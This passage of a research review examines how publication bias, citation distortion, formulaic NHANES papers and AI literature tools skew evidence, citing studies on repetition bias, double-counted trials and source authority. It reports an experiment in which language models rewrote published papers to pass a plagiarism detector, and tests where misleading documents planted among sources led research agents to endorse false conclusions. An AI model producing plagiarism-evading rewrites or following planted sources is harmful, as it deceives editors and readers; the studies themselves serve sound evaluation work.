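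A reader would find 34 papers for the drug and 8 against. This calculation is rough and probably too pessimistic, because a doubtful trial of a drug that works a little is easier to present as a success than a trial of a drug that does nothing. A reviewer who checked the 42 published papers against their protocols might catch many of the 29 failures presented as successes, but would still miss the 58 unpublished trials. An AI tool that searches only published papers would miss them too, however many papers it reads.

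### Citation distortion

Once a result is published, other researchers decide whether to cite it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped the citations among papers that discussed one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that beta-amyloid, a protein best known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, also forms in myositis patients' muscle fibres and injures them.

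Greenberg mapped the citations behind one claim about a rare disease and found that authors mostly cited the experiments that supported the claim and passed over those that weakened it. Many of the papers that repeated the claim contained no data on it. They cited the supportive experiments, or reviews that cited them, which gave readers more routes to the claim while the evidence stayed much the same. Some authors also stated as fact what the paper they cited had only proposed as a hypothesis. Because Greenberg chose a single claim, his map can't be used to estimate how common this is in science, but it does explain how repeated citation can give a claim authority without new data.

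An early lead can also persist without any such bias. In a model that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published in 1976, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. Sociologists call this kind of advantage the Matthew effect. Suppose the three unsound vitamin D papers have ten citations each and the better one has two. The next citation then has a 94% chance (30/32) of going to an unsound paper. On average, the unsound papers' share of citations stays at 94% however many more follow.

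The unsound papers' share of citations grows if authors favour cited papers more than in proportion to their citation counts. If the chance of a citation depends on the square of the existing count, the unsound papers get the next citation with probability 300/304, or 98.7%, and their lead tends to widen. It therefore matters whether AI tools reproduce the human preference for cited papers or strengthen it.

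### Papers produced in bulk

Researchers can also add volume by writing the same kind of paper repeatedly. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that linked a single predictor to a single health condition and found 341. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

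Twenty-eight of these papers each linked a different factor or measurement to depression, with very few repeats, and every one reported a statistically significant result. Anyone who tests enough variables will find some significant links by chance, so a team that tested all 28 together would normally have applied a stricter standard. Suchak and colleagues applied one, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and by a factor that allows for tests that depend on one another, and divides by the rank. For 28 tests the factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, or about 3.93. One of the papers concerned vitamin D. Its p-value was 0.032, which ranks 23rd, so the corrected value is

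0.032 × 28 × 3.93 / 23 = 0.153,

well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant.

That number depends a good deal on the method. The milder and more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out the factor of 3.93, and all 28 links would pass it because the largest p-value was 0.044. But both calculations count only the published links as tests. A recent NHANES cycle recorded more than 700 variables, and researchers may have tried many before finding one to publish. If they ran 100 tests to get the 28 published links, the vitamin D result would have an adjusted p-value of 0.14 even under the milder correction.

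The choice of survey years also suggests that researchers searched for significant results. Fourteen of the papers examined the same marker of inflammation, and ten of these used only some of the available survey years, often without explanation. Two papers linked that marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed for 1999 to 2020.

Maupin and colleagues looked for papers that tested the same predictor against the same outcome in the same national population. They found 411, covering 156 pairs of predictor and outcome. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. In one year, six papers reported on the link between chronic kidney disease and a score for oxidative balance, which is roughly how far diet and habits protect cells from damage. A single journal sometimes published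 the same pairing more than once.

Repeated analyses of one survey add very little information. The formulaic papers most often used data from 2007 to 2018, followed by 2005 to 2018. If two teams studied the same question, each using one of those periods, they would share six of seven survey cycles. If the cycles were equal in size, the teams' sampling errors would have a correlation of √(6/7), or about 0.93. Under the formula for the effective number of studies, the two papers would count as 2/(1 + 0.93), or about 1.04, independent studies. They would probably share biases too. For example, if neither team adjusted for access to food, both would find the same misleading link.

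It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The rise began around the time ChatGPT came out, but neither study measured how many of the papers were written with help from AI. Maupin and colleagues did test whether such papers would be easy to produce with AI. They had language models rewrite published NHANES papers as three new manuscripts, altered the numbers to fit a slightly different group of participants, and ran the manuscripts through a leading plagiarism detector. Each manuscript took about two hours to produce. The overall similarity scores were 26%, 19% and 14%, and no single source accounted for more than 5%, so none would have triggered an automatic warning.

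Free software that extracts and analyses NHANES data with a few commands may also have contributed to the increase in formulaic papers. Suchak and colleagues report that the share of these papers with a lead author based in China rose from 2 of 25 in 2014–2020 to 292 of 316 in 2021–2024. They suggest that career incentives there and small groups able to produce papers in large numbers may play a part. Some of the papers may come from paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell the authorship.

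The problem extends beyond one survey. The *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* mention similar warnings about UK Biobank, a large British store of health and genetic data. Formulaic papers based on it use genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure and link them to a disease without explaining why the two should be related.

### What a model remembers

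A language model that answers without searching relies on what it learned in training, and its training text presumably mentions famous papers more often than obscure ones. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the references in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to supply them from memory. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The gap remained when the researchers compared papers of similar age, venue, title length and number of authors.

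A model may recall famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. Because only real papers have citation counts, part of the gap could arise because garbled references to obscure papers were left out of the comparison. The same group addressed this in a larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). The study gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers from across the sciences and humanities and asked for as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the suggestions matched a real paper. For each paper, the study then compared these real suggestions with an equal number of the paper's own most-cited references. The model's suggestions still had more citations.

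About 90% of the real papers GPT-4o suggested were among the 10% most cited for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for human reference lists. The model therefore amplified the human preference for highly cited papers. If authors used its suggestions unfiltered, citations would become more concentrated. However, it was less biased than people toward the authors' own earlier papers.

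The pattern extends beyond OpenAI's models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models from seven developers for references in four fields and checked nearly 70,000 of them against bibliographic databases. The median citation count of the real references ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, while Naser puts the medians for the fields at 50 to 100. That comparison exaggerates the bias, though. Naser asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, so the models were following instructions when they listed famous papers. Human reference lists also favour highly cited papers, which makes them a fairer baseline than the whole field.

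Naser's results also suggest that models that invent fewer references can cite more famous papers. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate of invented references, 11%, and its real ones had a median of 1,036 citations. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 57%, and its real ones had a median of 362. A reference that only one model proposed was real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a reference that three or more models proposed. Because models seldom invent the same paper, volume is good evidence that a paper exists, but only of that. A user who kept only the references that several models agreed on would probably end up with a list of even more famous papers.

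If models recall papers because those papers appeared often in their training data, they should recall papers with more exposure better. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. The scores of 17 models on a paper's questions had a correlation of only 0.15 with its later citations. The correlation was slightly higher, 0.19, for papers from 2024, most of which had almost no citations when the models were trained, so the models can't simply have learned which papers were already highly cited. Other kinds of exposure, such as online discussion, may explain part of the models' preference for certain papers, but such a small correlation leaves most of it unexplained.

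### What a search tool retrieves

Most research tools now search before they answer, which should help with papers too obscure for a language model to recall. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, rewrites the user's question as two queries, one to find keywords in about 108 million abstracts and one to find passages with a similar meaning in about 12 million full papers. It ranks the results by how well they match the question, keeps the top 50 passages, picks out quotations, sorts them by theme and writes a report, without assessing the quality of the studies at any step.

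Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked Asta ten questions about research metrics, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact. In the first round, the ten reports cited 262 papers. The median citation count of these papers ranged from 4 to 62 depending on the question. About a fifth had more than 100 citations, and 28 had none. Without figures for the field as a whole, one can't say whether Asta favours popular papers. But these medians are far below the hundreds or thousands found when models cite papers from memory, and a tool that strongly favoured famous papers would be unlikely to cite 28 with no citations.

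Matching by text can, however, favor near-duplicates. A paper whose title names a predictor and an outcome closely matches a question about that pair, and if six papers have such titles, all six match. Because Asta keeps a fixed number of passages, these papers can crowd out one that approached the question differently. The written report can then cite the same papers repeatedly. In the first round, the 262 papers were cited 743 times in the text, nearly three times each on average, and the report with the fewest sources cited its eight papers 38 times. A reader who sees a citation after every sentence may not notice how few studies the report cites.

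The selection was also unstable. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked the same questions again four days later, between 34% and 95% of the papers cited in the first report appeared in the second. A single report is therefore a poor guide to which studies a tool tends to cite.

After retrieval, a model often has to choose among candidate papers, and the records it reads may include each paper's journal, authors and citation count. These are authority signals, which indicate standing but don't themselves measure quality. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) isolated their effect in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They wrote 250 questions on computer science topics and, for each question, asked eight models to recommend one of ten candidate papers. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors'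 h-indices and institutions. The researchers then swapped the authority signals of prestigious and obscure papers, left the titles and abstracts unchanged, and asked again.

The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases overall, and in 22% to 27% of cases for the three most advanced models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). These figures probably overstate the effect, because a model at the default settings used here can give different answers to the same question. The researchers did not ask the unchanged questions twice to measure how often this happened.

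The overall spread of recommendations is a better guide, because random variation should roughly cancel out over thousands of answers. The top-tier papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their true signals attached, compared with 32.5% after the swap. Across the eight models, about a fifth of all recommendations moved away from these papers when their prestige was removed.

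Citation counts seem to have had little effect on which papers the models recommended. In another version of the test, the researchers inflated the authority signals of middling papers. When a recommendation changed, it moved to a paper with a higher overall authority score 68% of the time. It moved to a paper from a more prestigious venue 72% of the time, leaving out ties, but to a paper with more citations only 51% of the time, no different from chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the inflated papers slightly less often than chance would predict. A well-known conference or journal name may therefore sway a model more than a large citation count, though the newer models in this test resisted both fairly well.

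The mix of authors among the candidate references may also affect which ones a model chooses. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested models on identical references under invented male or female author names. With equal numbers of each, the models showed no significant preference. When men's names were the majority in pools of 30 or more, three of the four models chose them more often than their share of the pool. The effect was weak or absent when women's names were the majority, so a preference for whatever is more common can't fully explain it.

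Evidence from film recommendation suggests that popularity bias is not inevitable. Jinadu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lichtenberg and colleagues in which language models showed less popularity bias than traditional recommender systems. Traditional systems are easy to improve on in this respect because they typically learn from what large numbers of people have watched. A language model can use a film's description to match it to a request, much as Asta matches passages to a question.

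### How a model writes about what it cites

A paper's influence on a reader also depends on how the citing text presents it. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 conference papers on language technology. Six models used the sentences on either side to write a replacement and choose the references. Another model judged whether each sentence supported the cited work, contrasted with it or merely mentioned it. Its judgments agreed with the majority of three human annotators at a kappa of 0.60.

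People had written contrasting citations 19% of the time, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the models. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases. Some loss is to be expected, because the models had to guess the purpose of a sentence they had not seen. But they replaced contrast with support in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, and support with contrast in only 3.6% to 7.6%. Random errors should have run about equally in both directions, because supporting and contrasting sentences were about equally common in the human text. Giving GPT-5.1 access to web search made almost no difference.

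The models also tended to choose older and more-cited papers than people did. The citation gap was widest for supporting sentences, where some models chose papers with around four times as many citations as the papers people chose. The gap was much narrower for contrasting sentences, where two models chose less-cited papers than people did.

This kind of writing could reinforce the pattern Greenberg found in the beta-amyloid literature. If researchers publish sentences in which a model has turned a dispute into an endorsement, later readers and tools will find fewer signs that the claim was disputed. However, people cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of the cases that Liu and colleagues could trace, while the models did so in at most 1.6%, so a claim that is prominent because a small group cite one another would gain less from a model's help.

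### Is citation count a fair proxy for quality?

One could argue that preferring highly cited papers is reasonable. Experts chose to cite them, and a paper with a thousand citations has probably had many readers who could have spotted a mistake. Even a weak correlation between citations and quality would help a tool that selects only the most cited papers. If the correlation were only 0.2 and both were normally distributed, papers in the top 1% for citations would be about half a standard deviation above average in quality, and about 70% of them would be better than the average paper.

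The evidence does not clearly show that more rigorous papers are cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), looked at papers in psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments other teams had repeated. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and this did not change after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and interesting results attract citations. Dougherty and Horne (2022) compared citation counts in psychology and neuroscience with several measures of rigour, including the strength of the statistical evidence and errors in the reported statistics. They found weak and inconsistent relationships, some negative.

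Both studies mainly cover the behavioural sciences, and researchers have tried to replicate only a modest number of papers. Citations may be a better guide in fields where later work depends directly on earlier results and would fail if those results were wrong. But if unsound papers become highly cited as often as sound ones, a high citation count has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is not evidence for or against the result.

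A raw citation count includes citations that contrast with a work or simply mention it, as well as those that support it. In the human-written sentences that Liu and colleagues examined, 21% of citations supported the cited work, 19% contrasted with it and 60% simply mentioned it.

Even if highly cited papers were reliably better, ranking by citations could still mislead readers, because judging whether a claim is true requires the evidence on both sides, and authors may cite one side much more than the other. A tool that ranked the beta-amyloid studies by citations would have returned the supportive experiments and missed most of the contrary ones. A reader could then appraise every paper on the list carefully and never learn that the contrary experiments existed.

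## Do language models follow the better evidence or the more repeated claim?

When a search returns studies on both sides of a question, the model writing the answer may follow the better evidence, the more prestigious source, or the claim that appears most often in its input. Repetition bias is the tendency to favour a claim because it is repeated. Researchers test for it by repeating a claim without adding evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

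In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models yes-or-no questions, each with two web pages that argued for opposite answers. The models mostly followed the page that was more relevant to the question. Features that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, made little difference. But a search usually returns many documents, and often several of them make the same point.

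### Repeating a weak source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used invented facts so that the models could not already know the answers. Each of the 7,440 test items had two small tables about the same fictional entity, such as a person or building. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's eye colour, and both versions were equally plausible. The model had to pick answer A or answer B.

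The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, first without naming any source and then with a source named above each table. The source preference is the difference:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named).

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50%, which rises to 62% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user. Its preference for the government source is then 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the items. They showed each pair in both orders because many models favour an answer based on its position.

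All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. When both tables had a source, the models as a group ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals, whether named people or social media users. They also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Because the sources were fictional, the models had no information about their accuracy and could rely only on signs of authority. Trusting a civil registry for a detail such as a date of birth is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't involve assessing evidence.

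Schuster and colleagues then pitted a government agency, the most preferred source, against social media users, the least preferred, and strengthened the users' side in three ways.

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average shift (percentage points) | Answer the models preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
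| One table headed by two users | 6.2 | Government |

Following two weak sources over one strong one can be correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the agency is right 80% of the time, each user is right 70% of the time, and they all err independently. The agency's table then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the two users together have one of 2.33², or about 5.4. The same calculation applies when both users are named above a single table, but the models' answers hardly shifted in that case. They shifted almost as much when one user's table appeared twice as when two users each gave the same table, so most of the shift came from the repetition rather than the extra source.

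The researchers tried to correct this by telling the models to identify which sources supported each answer and assess their credibility. They added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards the government source, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking. One likely reason is that the models had to answer at once, so they couldn't first list the sources behind each answer, as instructed.

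Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, worked better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, and trained it to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original gave without one. The training minimised

0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition),

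where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical. If the original gives the government's answer 60% and the copy gives it 30% after the rival table is repeated, the second divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. Training reduces this by pushing the copy back towards 60%. The first term keeps the copy close to the original when nothing is repeated.

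The training examples used only newspapers and named people as sources. The test used government agencies and social media users, with new entities and a prompt that asked the model to consider credibility. The last column of this table is the original preference minus the effect of repetition, so a negative number means that the model preferred the repeated rival claim.

| Test | Model | Preference for government | Shift when the rival is repeated | Preference left |
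| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government against no named source | Original | 29.6 | 45.9 | −16.3 |
| Government against no named source | Fine-tuned | 21.5 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Government against social media | Original | 3.4 | 33.2 | −29.8 |
| Government against social media | Fine-tuned | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

The bias fell by 79% in one test and 78% in the other, and the model still preferred the government source in both, though only slightly over social media. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned only one small model. They note that removing duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their simple setting, but real papers seldom repeat each other word for word. Training a model to ignore repetition could also make it ignore real agreement, since the fine-tuned model treated two users with separate tables more like two users who shared one.

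### Paraphrases against separate documents

A test with differently worded documents is closer to what a research tool reads. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built such a dataset, GroupQA, from real web pages. It has 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents, or about nine per question. The documents are split almost evenly between yes and no. Each one is the paragraph of a web page that best matches the question.

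In the main test, a model first answered a question without any documents. Naphade then showed it up to ten documents that all supported the opposite answer, and recorded whether the answer flipped. In one version, the documents came from different pages. In the other, they were another model's paraphrases of a single document.

| Model | Answers flipped by separate documents | Answers flipped by paraphrases | Separate documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
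| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns give the average number of documents needed to flip an answer, among answers that flipped. Paraphrases flipped more answers than separate documents did for every model, but each flip took more of them on average. For Llama-3.1-70B, separate documents were more effective when the model saw only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as more were added. Naphade concludes that the models confuse repetition with consensus.

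That conclusion may be too strong. GroupQA averages between four and five documents on each side of a question, so there may often have been fewer than ten separate documents to use, while a model can write as many paraphrases as the test requires. This difference could produce the same crossover. But even if the two kinds of document were equally persuasive, the result would be troubling, because nine paraphrases of a page add no evidence to it.

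Repetition had less effect on Llama-3.1-70B when the model had already been given one document for each answer. It then took more documents to change the model's answer, and separate documents kept more of their influence than paraphrases did. The smaller models did not show this consistently. A tool that deliberately retrieves evidence against a claim might therefore reduce repetition bias as well as giving a fairer account.

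With one document on each side, models were also more likely to keep their original answer if the document that agreed with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5%. This primacy effect is small compared with the effect of repetition, but search tools rank their results, so it would tend to give higher-ranked documents more influence.

Naphade also tested whether a model can identify the document that influenced it most. For each of 200 questions, Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B all the documents and asked it to name the one whose removal would change its answer most. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of "yes". The model named the right document in only 26% of cases. That is better than the roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents, but too low for a user to rely on. The test may be harsh, though. Naphade reports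 that all the documents together moved this model's probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average, so the most influential document may often have had only slightly more effect than the next.

GroupQA labels each document as strong, medium or weak based on features such as citations or expert testimony. Naphade considered these labels too subjective to use in the experiments. The results therefore compare repetition with variety and do not show whether one strong document would outweigh several weak ones.

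### Two papers from one trial

Repetition can be less obvious in medical literature, where one clinical trial can lead to a main report, a safety analysis, a subgroup analysis and a long-term follow-up, each with its own title and authors. These papers can contain different results, but they all describe the same patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate studies.

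One of their examples is the claim that the drug erenumab reduces how often adults get migraines, compared with placebo. The model starts with the main report of the STRIVE trial, published in 2017. The researchers then consider two more papers, a 2021 analysis of the STRIVE data and a 2018 report of a separate trial called ARISE. Both support the claim, but only the ARISE report corroborates it independently.

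The researchers gave GPT-5.5 two tasks about these papers, in separate conversations. In the recognition task, the model saw both papers and had to say which was independent of the STRIVE report. It chose ARISE in all ten attempts, five with each order of the papers. In the aggregation task, it saw the STRIVE report and one added paper, assessed the support for the claim, and marked which features the combined evidence had, such as independent corroboration. When the added paper was the later STRIVE analysis, GPT-5.5 marked it as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

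The same thing happened with a drug for asthma and one for kidney disease. Across the three claims, GPT-5.5 was right in all 30 recognition attempts and wrong in all 15 aggregation attempts. Krishna and colleagues also tested nine claims by adding an exact copy of a paper the model had already seen, and it never treated the copy as new evidence. Checking only whether a model ignores exact copies would therefore miss the problem.

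Counting one trial twice can distort a pooled result even when both trials are sound. Suppose the STRIVE and ARISE estimates each had a variance of 1. Their average would have a variance of 1/2 and a standard error of 0.71. If a reviewer enters STRIVE twice, it gets two-thirds of the weight, and the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1/3), or 0.58. The true standard error is √(4/9 + 1/9), or 0.75, so the reviewer's interval is about 23% too narrow. The estimate is also less precise than one that counts each trial once.

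The wording of the task may partly explain GPT-5.5's mistake. In the recognition prompt, the researchers explained that a follow-up or secondary analysis of the same study is not independent. They did not define independence in the aggregation prompt, so the model may have used a looser meaning, such as counting each separate publication as independent. When they added a rule about papers from the same trial to the aggregation prompt for the kidney disease claim, GPT-5.5 avoided the error in all five attempts. In another test, on treatment for septic shock, GPT-5.5 had the rule from the start and was right in all 20 attempts. But people who ask a research tool a question rarely explain what counts as an independent study, so the prompt without a definition is closer to ordinary use.

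Krishna and colleagues tested a fuller version of this remedy on two more claims, one about early treatment for HIV and one about immunotherapy for lung cancer. They gave the models identifiers for each trial and told them to group the papers by study before judging the evidence. The table shows how often each model wrongly marked a second paper from the same trial as independent, before and after this instruction.

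| Model | HIV treatment | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | No valid answers | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, then no valid answers |

GPT-5.5 still counted papers from separate trials as independent, so it had not simply become reluctant to credit new evidence. The instruction failed completely for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-4B had correctly identified the independent trial in every recognition attempt for both claims, so its problem was applying the distinction. Gemma-3-4B's answers often depended on the order of the papers, which suggests that it couldn't reliably make the distinction.

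The researchers had already linked each paper to its trial, and the instruction relied on those identifiers. A tool would have to link the papers itself, and some papers do not give a registration number. The experiment is also small, and only five claims tested this problem in isolation. Repeating a question five times shows whether the answer is stable but adds no new clinical cases. The main measure was whether the model marked the evidence as independently corroborated. A model can get that wrong and still reach the right verdict on the drug, though it would overstate how many studies support the verdict.

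GPT-5.5 did well on other parts of weighing evidence and did not simply add up favourable papers. Krishna and colleagues gave it positive results from the wrong group of patients, such as women with recurrent ovarian cancer for a claim about first-line treatment, and it set these aside in all 15 attempts. It also noted the conflict in all 15 attempts where a new study contradicted the claim.

### Do stronger models count copies?

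Many of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) included two more capable ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people. For each claim, they showed the model one news report or several, then asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

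| Model | One report | Three copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The copies strongly affected the two smaller models, but the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance, and with the note it accepted none of the claims. More copies did not always raise acceptance. With ten copies, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both lower than with three.

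A forced choice between true and false can hide repetition bias as well as exaggerate it. When Metales and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer "unsure", it was mostly unsure after one report and accepted only 11% of the claims. It accepted 59% after three copies of the report and 100% after three differently worded reports. The copies raised acceptance by 48 percentage points, compared with 12 when the model had to choose.

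The result for differently worded reports matters more for research, since papers that analyse the same survey use different words. Accepting such reports is not clearly a mistake, because nothing in the prompt ruled out that three reporters had each checked the facts. When a note explained that the reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell to 36%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 97%. Even the stronger model discounted rewrites less than it discounted exact copies.

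Newer models can do much better when they have the necessary numbers. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on 2,976 problems, each with an exact correct answer. In each problem, two sources each give three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Any single report is right 65% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The prompt also states how strongly the errors in one source's reports are correlated, which determines how much evidence the second and third reports add.

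With a correlation of zero, three reports that agree have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.86³, or 6.4. With a correlation of 1 they are copies, and the ratio stays at 1.86. The calculation for a correlation of 0.3 shows what happens in between. In that case, the source itself is right 74.9% of the time, and each report reverses what the source holds 19.9% of the time. If the true answer is yes, the probability that all three reports are yes is

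0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387.

If the true answer is no, it is

0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135.

The likelihood ratio is 0.387/0.135, or 2.87, so the three reports provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent ones. The 1.7 figure is the effective number of studies again, calculated for yes-or-no reports instead of measurements.

Claude Opus 5.5 gave a probability within 0.001 of the correct one in all but two of the 2,976 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreement at every level of correlation.

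| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct likelihood ratio of three agreeing reports | Independent reports they are worth | Weight Haiku 5.5 gave them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku treated three copies almost as if they were three independent reports. Its small size may not be the only reason, because Shao and colleagues ran it with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sol reasoned before they answered. GPT-6 Luna, another small model run without reasoning, made the opposite error. It gave the reports too little weight and stayed too close to the starting probability.

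Telling the model to use only the first report from each source had mixed results. When the reports were copies, this nearly eliminated Haiku's errors. But when the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. Their mean squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to an error of about 21 percentage points. The same could happen with two papers from one trial if the second contains new results, so grouping papers by study should not mean discarding all but one.

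Shao and colleagues also described the correlation to the models only in words, without giving its exact value. The number of answers within 0.001 of the correct one fell from all 998 to 319 for Opus and 435 for Sol. Some loss was unavoidable because the models lacked the numbers they needed. Opus's errors seem to have been modest. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, it treated three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones instead of 1.70.

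These results and those of Krishna and colleagues concern different skills. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol can discount dependent reports when the prompt describes the dependence. GPT-5.5 can identify papers from the same trial when asked. A research tool has to do both without prompting, while reading dozens of papers for another purpose. It also has to distinguish the number of records it retrieved from the number of sources behind them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this distinction. None of these experiments tested whether the newest models do all of this in a long report.

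### From short answers to research reports

A model that writes out its answer can explain a disagreement instead of choosing a side. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this, using 458 questions with about nine real search results each. Expert annotators judged whether the results for each question differed and why, for example because some pages were out of date or because research findings conflicted. The models generally wrote accurate answers based on their sources but often mishandled the disagreement, for instance by failing to present both sides of a debate. Prompting them to first reason about the type of conflict improved their answers substantially.

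That suggests forced choices underestimate what models can do. But where research findings conflict, as on whether fasting helps people with diabetes, Cattan and colleagues expect a neutral summary of the different views, which is not the same as weighing the evidence. A tool could meet that standard by giving a careful trial and a poor one equal space. Only five of the benchmark's 458 questions involved misinformation, so it also provides little evidence about how models respond to false claims.

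Two studies directly tested how research agents, which plan their own searches and write up the results, handle false claims. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) placed misleading documents among the sources available to Gemini Deep Research and to two other agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion without a misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did when one was included. Adding more misleading documents made little difference, but the source's apparent authority and style of presentation mattered.

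This is compatible with the experiments on repetition, because one document can have so much influence that the next adds little. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern when it accepted 93% of false claims after a single report. Removing duplicates would not protect an agent that one report can mislead.

The other study, *DRNOISE* (2026), suggests how a single claim can have so much influence. An agent using GPT-5.4 had to answer questions by piecing together evidence from several sources, while another document stated a false answer outright. With the false answer available, the agent averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and followed the complete trail of evidence in 16% of cases instead of 45%. It usually found some of the true evidence but stopped before finding the rest. Part of the problem may be that the agent accepts a ready-made answer before it has much evidence to weigh.

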